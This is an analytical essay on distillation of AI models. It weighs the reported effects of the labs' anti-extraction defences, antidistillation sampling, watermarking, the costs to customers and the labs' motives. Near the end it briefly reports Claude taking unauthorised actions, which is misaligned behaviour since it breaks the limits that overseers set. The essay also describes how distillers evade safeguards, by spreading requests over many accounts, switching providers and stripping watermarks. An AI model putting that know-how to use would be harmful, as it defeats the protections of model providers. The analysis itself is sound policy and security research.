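Companies can detect distillation more reliably by looking at many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If distillers send a certain kind of prompt twice as often as other customers do, each such prompt doubles the odds that an account belongs to a distiller, and ten independent ones multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Distillers weaken this evidence by spreading their requests over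 many accounts and mixing them with other people's. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can undo some defences, and they think defences that work on whole batches of requests could do better than those that protect one answer at a time.

Anthropic and OpenAI also share technical indicators with other companies. If Anthropic finds a network of fake accounts, OpenAI can look for the same network among its own customers.

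### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

| What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude | 90% to 99% fewer |
| OpenAI: test attacks that extracted reasoning from earlier requests | Success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% |
| OpenAI: test attacks that extracted reasoning about the current request | Success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% |

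Anthropic has estimated how much its safeguards reduce extraction by real distillers. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This is a wide range, equivalent to between 1% and 10% of the earlier number.

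Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic noticed 90, but now they take 25 and it notices 5. Anthropic would measure a fall of 94%, when the true fall was 75%. The timing could also distort the estimate, because campaigns come in bursts. The DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic described in September lasted only 14 days, so extraction would have dropped afterwards even without new defences.

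Anthropic calls its evidence "early" and acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the new defences. This matters because the developers with the most to gain have skilled engineers and have had little time to adapt.

OpenAI's percentages come from internal tests. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes the fall from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra as an average. The fall was smaller for reasoning about the current request.

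If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a distiller needs an average of $1/p$ attempts for one success. That number rose from about two to 500 for earlier reasoning, and from about four to 111 for the current request. A distiller will use whichever attack works best, so its success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, and it now needs 60 times as many attempts. This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the 270-fold increase for earlier reasoning alone.

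An average can also include one attacker that succeeds far more often than the rest. DoNews reports that OpenAI used six attacker models. If one had succeeded 5.4% of the time and the other five had always failed, the average would still be 0.9%, but a real distiller would copy the one that worked. OpenAI's use of adversarial training is another reason for caution, because a model may resist the attacks it trained on better than new ones.

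### What a distiller could still collect

In February, Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. If defences had blocked 90% of them, MiniMax would still have had 1.3 million, more than the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. If they had blocked 99%, it would have had 130,000, still 12 times the 10,750 examples that the Shanghai researchers used to train a Qwen model.

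This example applies Anthropic's percentage to exchanges, but the percentage refers to reasoning tokens. An exchange is one request and its reply, which may run to thousands of tokens. A distiller could make 13 million exchanges, lose almost all the hidden reasoning, and still keep every final answer.

The same calculation can be done in tokens if we assume a length for the reasoning in each exchange. If each of MiniMax's exchanges had revealed 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the total would have been 26 billion. A reduction of 90% to 99% would leave 260 million to 2.6 billion, or about 6% to 60% of the roughly 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

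Cutting a distiller's data by 99% can reduce what the student model learns by much less than 99%. When Muennighoff and colleagues discarded 98% of their Gemini examples, their student model kept 88% of its improvement on the AIME maths competition if they selected the best examples, but only about 38% if they selected at random. These percentages are rough because the AIME has 30 questions, but they suggest that a defence limits learning more if the distiller cannot choose which examples get through.

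The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on how much computing power the developer has for training.

To measure how its defences affect a student model's capability, a company would have to train the same student twice, once on everything a distiller could extract before the defences and once on what it could extract afterwards. Anthropic's comparison of full traces with summaries is a step towards this, but it compares two kinds of data rather than what a distiller could extract before and after the defences.

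### Altering or marking the answers

Academic researchers have proposed defences that change the text itself. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher favour words that would harm a student trained on them. The company uses a small stand-in for the student, with parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell(\theta)$ that is high when the stand-in does badly on, say, maths problems. Training the stand-in on a token $x$ moves its parameters in the direction $\nabla\log p_\theta(x)$. To a first approximation, this changes the loss in proportion to

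$$\Delta(x)=\nabla \ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla \log p_\theta(x)$$

A positive $\Delta(x)$ means that learning from the token makes the stand-in worse. The teacher then draws its next token from an altered distribution:

$$q(x)\propto p_T(x)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the usual sampling temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%. If the second word is harmful enough that the defence triples its weight relative to the first, its probability rises to 56% and it becomes the more likely choice.

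This defence makes the teacher less likely to give its best answer. In the ETH Zurich tests, the teacher lost about half as much accuracy as the student, and cleaning the data recovered much of the student's loss. The company must also run the stand-in model alongside the teacher, which adds to its computing costs. Distillers may notice the change. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers have systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures.

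A watermark does not prevent distillation but can provide evidence of it. In the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new token. The model slightly favours green ones. If green words make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens $G$ in a text of $N$ tokens and compute

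$$z=\frac{G-\gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In a passage of 200 tokens with $\gamma=0.5$, ordinary writing should contain about 100 green tokens. A passage with 130 gives $z\approx 4.2$, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 passages. A stronger preference for green tokens makes the watermark easier to detect but the writing worse. Code is particularly hard to watermark because often only one token can correctly come next.

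A student trained on watermarked text can pick up some of this preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected the preference with high confidence in an open-weight student even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. Many of the developers accused of distillation publish their weights, so outsiders could test their models this way. The results would be better public evidence than Anthropic's private records, provided an independent body held the secret rule.

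But a distiller can remove the mark. Pan and colleagues, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), removed it from student models either by rewriting the training data or by adjusting the students' outputs afterwards. The second approach kept the skills the students had learned. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to make the mark more effective by choosing words that a student is especially likely to learn from. Its fingerprints give stronger evidence than ordinary watermarks for the same loss of quality, but they still help only after someone has trained the copy.

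### The cost to legitimate customers

许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for reasoning extraction wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, a rate close to that of the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The rate is low, but large customers will still notice it. A company that sends Claude 10 million legitimate requests a month could have up to 10,000 blocked by mistake. If the errors fell at random, an AI agent that makes 200 requests to finish one job would have up to an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

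False alarms are probably not random. Teachers asking for worked solutions, engineers checking an agent's reasoning and companies using distillation legitimately all write prompts that look more like an illicit distiller's. CNAS mentions Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download. A customer that wants to make similar use of a language model may need the owner's permission and still be flagged.

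Even an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms if distillation is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and the classifier blocks all of those requests and 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 1,000 from distillers and 999 from legitimate customers. This evidence might justify blocking a request, but it would not justify closing the customer's account.

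Until 24 September 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its safeguards blocked. It now does if the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, who also face tighter usage limits if they persist. Customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake, but this should be at most around 0.1% of their bill if blocked requests cost about as much as others. Anthropic could refund customers who appeal successfully and still charge distillers for their attempts.

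The limits on reusing reasoning create more work for developers. Some programs update the date in Claude's instructions during a conversation, shorten old tool results to save money, or add and remove tools. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each of these changes can invalidate the later reasoning. The program then gets an error, or Claude continues without the reasoning, depending on what the developer chose.

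By default, this rule applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Existing customers therefore avoid a sudden failure, but the defence covers fewer accounts. The cutoff date can also mislead developers who sell tools, because according to Claude Platform Docs, a tool may work on its maker's older account and fail on a customer's newer one. Developers can avoid the problem by adding to a conversation without editing earlier parts, but some will have to rebuild how their programs manage long tasks.

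Customers also lose out when a program moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to a cheaper Claude model, because the cheaper model cannot use Fable's reasoning. The same happens when a classifier blocks a request and an older model takes over. If the classifier blocks a harmless request, the customer may therefore get a weaker model that also lacks the reasoning behind the work so far.

### Why success at one company may not stop the spread

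A distiller that Anthropic blocks can go to OpenAI, Google or a company that resells their models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers and have software that switches automatically when one blocks them. If a developer collects a quarter of its exchanges from each of four providers and one of them blocks 99% of its share, the developer loses about 25% of the total, or nothing if it sends the blocked requests to the other three.

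Distillers lose something by switching providers if the best one offers something the others lack. Anthropic says that distillers sought the skills in which Claude was most distinctive, such as coding and using tools. But Zhipu's conduct, as Anthropic describes it, shows that this loss can be small. When Claude Fable's safeguards hindered it, Zhipu used two other American models and still released a model with strong hacking skills.

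Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for publishing its methods, and urged other model developers and resellers to adopt similar defences. They may be reluctant, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing to serve distillers. A smaller provider might prefer not to investigate a customer that buys so much.

Even if every American company adopted good defences, distillers could turn to open-weight models, many of which permit distillation. In Epoch AI's comparison, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so a blocked developer would have a slightly less advanced model to distil. That gap might widen if the defences worked, because some open-weight models may owe part of their progress to distilling closed ones.

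Bans also do nothing about data that distillers already have. Anthropic says Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. A good explanation of how to repair a memory error stays correct after Anthropic closes the account used to get it. Practice tasks with automatic tests stay useful even longer, because each new student model can attempt them again. Old answers lose value as the student approaches the level of the model that wrote them, so stored data helps a developer catch up with last summer's Claude more than with next year's.

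Developers also make progress without distilling rivals' models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher model. Better defences could have delayed R1 or made it more expensive, but they could not have kept DeepSeek from discovering that a model can learn to reason this way.

### When a delay makes people safer

Distillation defences can stop a rival from ever getting a dangerous capability only if the rival has no other way to develop it and gives up. Otherwise they delay the rival, and how long depends on how much work distillation was saving.

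Epoch AI's tentative estimate, that distillation reduces the computation a developer needs severalfold, gives a rough idea of that length. Suppose distillation multiplies a developer's effective computing power by $s$, while better chips, larger budgets and improved methods multiply it by $g$ each year. Losing distillation completely would set the developer back by

$$D=\frac{\ln s}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

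With a threefold saving and tenfold yearly growth, the delay is just under six months. If the defences only reduced the saving to twofold, the delay would be about two months. The growth rate is an assumption, and a defence that blocked one particular skill might delay it by more or less than the average.

A delay of two months can still be useful if defenders know the danger and can act in that time. Software flaws are the clearest case. If a company has 300 serious flaws in its products and can repair 100 a month, delaying attackers' access to a flaw-finding tool by two months leaves them 100 flaws to find instead of 300. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tries to use such a head start by giving outside organisations access to its models to find and repair flaws. It says it is extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

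The same two months would give less protection against biological weapons. Developing a vaccine or getting laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material usually takes much longer, so a short delay helps mainly if that work is nearly finished. A delay also helps if the developer uses it to build better safeguards or decides, after seeing test results, to keep its weights private.

Some defenders lose out during the delay. A small security team that cannot get Anthropic's best models might rely on a cheap open-weight one to check its own software. If the defences against distillation delay that model, they delay the team's repairs as well as attacks. The delay makes people safer only if defenders who already have access to the best models fix more flaws than those without access would have fixed. This is more likely when companies give access to the people who maintain widely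 used software.

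## What does the labs' own conduct reveal about their motives?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have done much of what they have done about distillation whether they cared only about their sales or only about keeping dangerous skills from spreading. Hiding Claude's reasoning from Moonshot, for example, serves both aims. Conduct is evidence of motive only when the two aims would lead a company to act differently, and the table gives five tests of that kind.

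| Test | A company mainly concerned with safety would | A company mainly concerned with its market would |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Restrict training on dangerous skills, whoever does it | Restrict training by competitors, whatever the subject |
| Cost | Give up sales when safety requires it | Act only where it loses little |
| Consistency | Be as careful about other routes, such as publishing weights | Be strict about distillation but relaxed about its own releases |
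| Conditionality | Let a rival distil if the rival kept good safeguards | Refuse, or charge a high price |
| Timing and audience | Warn when it finds a danger, and give everyone the same reasons | Warn when it wants laws or investment, and adjust the reasons to suit |

Anthropic also has a third aim, which complicates the tests. In a July 2026 statement for the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his main worry was that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build more powerful models than the United States. His second was the misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A company with these priorities would try to hold back Chinese developers even if their safeguards were excellent.

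### The money at stake

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. If cheap copies of Claude forced it to cut prices by 10%, and it sold no more as a result, it would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue a quarter.

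Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, so it has a strong interest in stopping rivals from selling something similar for less.

Anthropic warned investors about distillation in its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company said that copying could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. It added that copies might lack its safety controls and could raise national security concerns.

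OpenAI is similarly exposed because it depends on selling access to its models. Google has less at stake because its parent company still earns most of its money from advertising.

### Scope: the contracts follow competition

All three companies' contracts ban customers from training competing models, whether or not those models are dangerous. The companies also focused on competition when they accused Chinese developers in early 2026. Toner told the Senate that all three found a breach of contract because the developers wanted to train direct competitors. Google's ban originally covered any machine learning model and was later narrowed to competing ones.

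The labs' motives are harder to infer from their technical restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning about poetry as well as software flaws, which seems too broad for a safety measure. But Anthropic has argued that a student model can gain dangerous abilities from harmless-looking exchanges. If so, a company worried only about safety would also protect a wide range of subjects. Anthropic could strengthen this defence by publishing the experiments behind it.

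Some of Anthropic's limits depend more on nationality than on danger or competition. When researchers objected to Claude Fable's restrictions on AI development, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards helped preserve an American advantage in chips and the software that runs them. For example, they would stop an adversary from using Claude to optimise its own chips. But the restrictions applied to American researchers too, so they were broader than this goal required.

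The scope of the contracts favours the commercial explanation for all three companies. But it is limited evidence of their motives today, because OpenAI and Google wrote their first bans in 2023, when their models had few dangerous skills to protect.

### Cost: what the companies have given up

Anthropic has the strongest record of costly restraint. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos but did not release it publicly, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, and its head of product told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its guardrails. Goldman (2026) notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic may have finished the guardrails by then, but it also had a commercial reason to release the model.

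Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has been more clearly expensive. The company refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute isn't about distillation, but it is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose money to limit how people use its models.

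On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models to make sure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

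Anthropic's pause on releasing its next model will probably cost it something, since a rival could release a better model in the meantime. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company kept selling its existing models and that its shares rose on the news. The rise suggests that investors were not expecting a large loss, but it does not prove that the pause was cheap, because many things can move a share price in a day.

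A company worried about copying might also hold back its best model for commercial reasons, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2, although its own staff were using it "heavily" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic gave up sales of the model but could still use it for research while keeping it away from distillers.

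Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned businesses is better evidence of its motives than the revenue it gave up by refusing to serve distillers, because any company would turn away a customer that was copying its product. The ban cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars and covered many firms that had never trained a model. A company protecting only its market would have kept those firms as customers, so the ban fits better with Amodei's concern about China.

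OpenAI has made a smaller sacrifice of the same kind. In August 2026 it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, but it released Astra the next month. There is less evidence of such a sacrifice by Google. Hiding Gemini's reasoning annoyed some developers, but that is a small drawback that a company protecting its market would readily accept.

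### Consistency: open weights and American distillers

Publishing a model's weights should concern anyone worried about the spread of dangerous skills at least as much as distillation does, because a person who downloads the weights gets the whole model. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models only after judging that they would add little risk. Those models show their full reasoning, and their licence allows distillation. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its best Gemini models closed.

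These releases fit the safety and commercial explanations equally well. Both companies gave away weaker models and kept the stronger ones, and a weaker model is both less dangerous and worth less. A harmless but commercially valuable model, such as the world's best translation system, would be a better test, because a company concerned only with safety would have no reason to keep that model's weights private.

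The companies' lobbying on open weights gives clearer evidence. On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. It noted that companies with closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open-weight ones. Within days, OpenAI and Google had joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others in signing a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

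The letter also defended distillation. Willison quotes its request that policymakers not confuse "legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation". OpenAI and Google can sign that without contradicting themselves, since they object only to distillation done without permission. OpenAI's position on open weights is less clear, because the company warned about the risks and opposed restrictions in the same week.

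Anthropic did not sign the letter. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, wrote that the missing names were more interesting than those on it. Others said that open-weight models threatened Anthropic's business. But The Next Web points out that Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so Anthropic had this worry before a strong Chinese competitor appeared.

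Amodei also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, though a ban would have helped Anthropic. He wrote that it would shield American AI companies from their rivals, which had "never been my goal". He called harmless open-weight models a public good and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic's own. These positions are good evidence against a purely commercial motive, but he still asked for government action on large-scale distillation, which would slow some of the same competitors.

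The companies seem less consistent about American distillers. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk, who was testifying under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". When the lawyer asked whether that meant yes, he said "Partly", according to Interconnects. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. Musk later said that companies normally use other AI models to "validate" their own, according to TechRound. But validation alone is not distillation, so this explains only part of what he had admitted.

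At least one leading American developer, xAI, has distilled OpenAI's models, although its own terms have forbidden customers to distil Grok. Musk did not say how much xAI had distilled or which versions of Grok it had trained that way.

Smaller American developers also distill rivals' models. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. He says the model owners have mostly not enforced their bans. They could argue that a small start-up is unlikely to build anything dangerous, but it is also unlikely to take much of their business.

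xAI is a better test because it is large. If OpenAI fears copies without safeguards, it should worry about an American copy as well as a Chinese one. If it fears competition, xAI sells to many of the same customers and should worry it more than MiniMax. Yet OpenAI's detailed accusations have been against Chinese developers. It may simply have better evidence against them, or it may expect Congress to care more about China. Either way, neither concern about safeguards nor concern about competition explains the choice well without adding national rivalry.

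Americans also build on Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several recent products from prominent US developers used Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia distilled its Nemotron models largely from such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not the companies involved, and Chinese developers often license their models for such uses, so this does not make the three companies inconsistent. But if the Chinese models contain skills taken from Claude, some of those skills have now reached American products with the Chinese developers' permission but not Anthropic's. A campaign against every distilled model would therefore hurt American companies that had never opened a false account.

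### Conditionality: would a careful rival get permission?

If Anthropic cared only about copies without safeguards, it could let a rival train on Claude's outputs if the rival promised to test its model for dangerous skills, keep the weights private and run filters as good as Anthropic's. None of the three companies has published terms on which a competitor could get permission to train on its leading models' outputs.

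The companies allow some distillation. OpenAI lets business customers train smaller OpenAI models on the outputs of larger ones, and in December 2024 Amazon began offering something similar for Claude on its Bedrock cloud service. In both cases the distilled model stays with the provider, which can keep filtering requests and charging for them, so the arrangement serves both safety and market protection.

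The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may authorise distillation to adapt models for specialised fields such as the life sciences. If developers granted permission based on danger alone, biology would be one of the last fields they opened up. They could still authorise such work safely by choosing their partners carefully, and a drug company is unlikely to sell a rival chatbot.

Google has come closest to a conditional licence. Its terms for the early Gemma models allowed anyone, including competitors, to distil them, but treated the result as a derivative of Gemma, so anyone who distributed it had to pass on Google's list of prohibited uses. The condition was weak because a list of prohibited uses does not stop anyone as a filter can. Still, it shows that Google could write a rule based on use instead of competition. Google chose that rule for models it gives away and kept the competition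 rule for Gemini, which it sells.

Anthropic could have a safety reason to refuse even a careful rival, because helping that rival would speed up the development of stronger models. But when it explained Claude Fable's restrictions, Anthropic said it worried about developers that might lack safeguards comparable to its own. OpenAI and Google could reasonably claim to meet that standard. Anthropic's offer to keep giving OpenAI access for safety evaluation shows that it can make exceptions for a rival, though not for training.

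The evidence from this test therefore leans towards the commercial explanation, but nobody has tried the test properly. If a rival with good safeguards applied publicly and Anthropic refused, the evidence for a commercial motive would be much stronger.

### Timing: Congress and investors

Several of the companies' disclosures came when they wanted something from the government or were preparing to sell shares.

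| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What the company wanted or was about to do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI accused DeepSeek of finding ways round its restrictions | Sent the accusation to a congressional committee |
| 23 February | Anthropic accused three Chinese developers | Urged tighter controls on chip exports |
| 12 October | Anthropic reported that its new defences were working | Published its S-1 two weeks later |
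| 20 November | OpenAI described its own defences | Asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls |

Coincidences like these are easy to find, because large AI companies lobby all year and often raise money. Anthropic was preparing to go public from at least early June until November, so anything it published in those months would look suspicious. The distillers' activity also explains some of the timing. Anthropic reported in September on campaigns that had run through July, and OpenAI took about two months to report the campaign it stopped on 28 July.

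The reasons the companies gave are more informative than the dates. In its October article, Anthropic listed the lack of robust safeguards first among its concerns. In its S-1, according to Zhou's summary, it listed lost distinctiveness and cheaper competitors first. The difference looks bad, but the law partly explains it, because a company has to warn investors about threats to its business. Anthropic also told investors that copies might lack its safety controls, so the two accounts overlap.

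Mowshowitz read the S-1 as playing down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Amodei took a different tone a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The share sale was over by then, so investors who relied on the S-1 had bought without seeing that statement.

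OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's reasoning, but it later opened its November 2026 article with the heading "Why distillation is a safety issue". Google, which calls distillation intellectual property theft, has been more open about its commercial interest.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The companies complaining about distillation built their models on other people's writing, often without permission. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how critics raised this point when Anthropic made its accusations in February. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, to authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. It also faced a case over taking text from Reddit.

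OpenAI had heard the same complaint a year earlier. *Distilling the arguments down*, from a newsletter on AI and copyright, recalls a headline from the technology site 404 Media mocking OpenAI for its anger that DeepSeek might have taken what OpenAI had itself stolen from everyone else. According to the newsletter, the backlash made the companies back away from complaining in public until they took their case to Congress in February 2026. AI companies now object to much the same thing authors accuse them of, which is using someone's work to build a product that competes with them.

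The companies reply that training on published work is fair use, meaning that copyright law allows it without permission. A judge accepted this argument from Anthropic for books it had bought lawfully. The companies can also argue that reading a public web page is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names to get data, and that their customers agree to terms, which authors never had the chance to set. But Anthropic is in a weak position to make this argument because it settled a case about how it had obtained books.

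If the charge of hypocrisy is fair, it weakens the commercial complaint most. A company that claims the right to learn from a novelist's books without paying can't easily object when a rival learns from its chatbot and pays for the answers.

The safety claim could still be true even if Anthropic had taken every one of its books illegally. GLM-5.3 would still be able to write exploits, its users would still be able to remove its refusals, and a hospital would be in just as much danger from an attack. Whether distillation makes such attacks more likely depends on what a student model learns and how its developer protects it.

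Hypocrisy matters when people have to take a company's word. Anthropic's counts of exchanges come from records that outsiders can't check, and a company that bends its principles when money is at stake may also skew its estimates in its own favor. Outside auditors could solve that problem by checking the records, without anyone having to decide whether Anthropic deserves sympathy.

### Can protecting a lead make AI safer?

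Amodei rejects the assumption, implicit in some of the evidence so far, that a company must be acting either for safety or for profit. He argues that a careful company can do more good if it is also successful, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead.

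If Amodei is right, protecting Claude from copying could also serve safety by preserving revenue that would pay for safety research. And it could give Anthropic a longer lead, which would let it slow down when it found a problem without a less careful company overtaking it.

The argument about revenue was probably stronger when Anthropic was small. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. A thousand safety researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, less than 1% of that. Anthropic can therefore afford much more safety research even if it stops no distillers. The largest use for additional money is computing power, which Anthropic needs for safety experiments but also for training stronger models.

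The argument about restraint is better. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. A six-week pause at every American company would cut that lead by more than a third if the open-weight developers kept going. Under the assumptions used earlier, good defences against distillation might delay Chinese developers by two to six months, more than making up for the pause.

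But OpenAI and Google are the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic while it waits, and neither needs to distil Claude to do it. Anthropic's defences therefore delay Chinese developers but do little to delay its closest rivals. To slow those rivals, it would need an agreement or a law that slowed them all. Amodei has called for such a law, which would block a model's training or release if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

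The main objection is that a successful company can use its lead to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it leads others to race too, whatever good example it sets. He also notes that by Amodei's own account a company can set that example from second place, which makes the lead harder to justify. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in September that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and describing a possible market of $30 trillion.

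There is evidence that Anthropic uses its success to go faster. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. In February 2026, two days after Anthropic accused the three Chinese developers, TBPN Digest (2026) reported that the company was loosening its core safety commitments and had cited competitive pressure. Anthropic faced that pressure even though it was near the front of the field at the time.

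Anthropic's conduct later in the year supports Amodei more. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did, at least briefly. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused new product features after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company with less money or a smaller lead might have found both decisions harder.

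Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that such pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with companies using the time to build serious controls. Anthropic's November delay is still voluntary. Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If Anthropic published the standard it had to meet and let outside evaluators check the result, people could see whether it was using its lead for safety.
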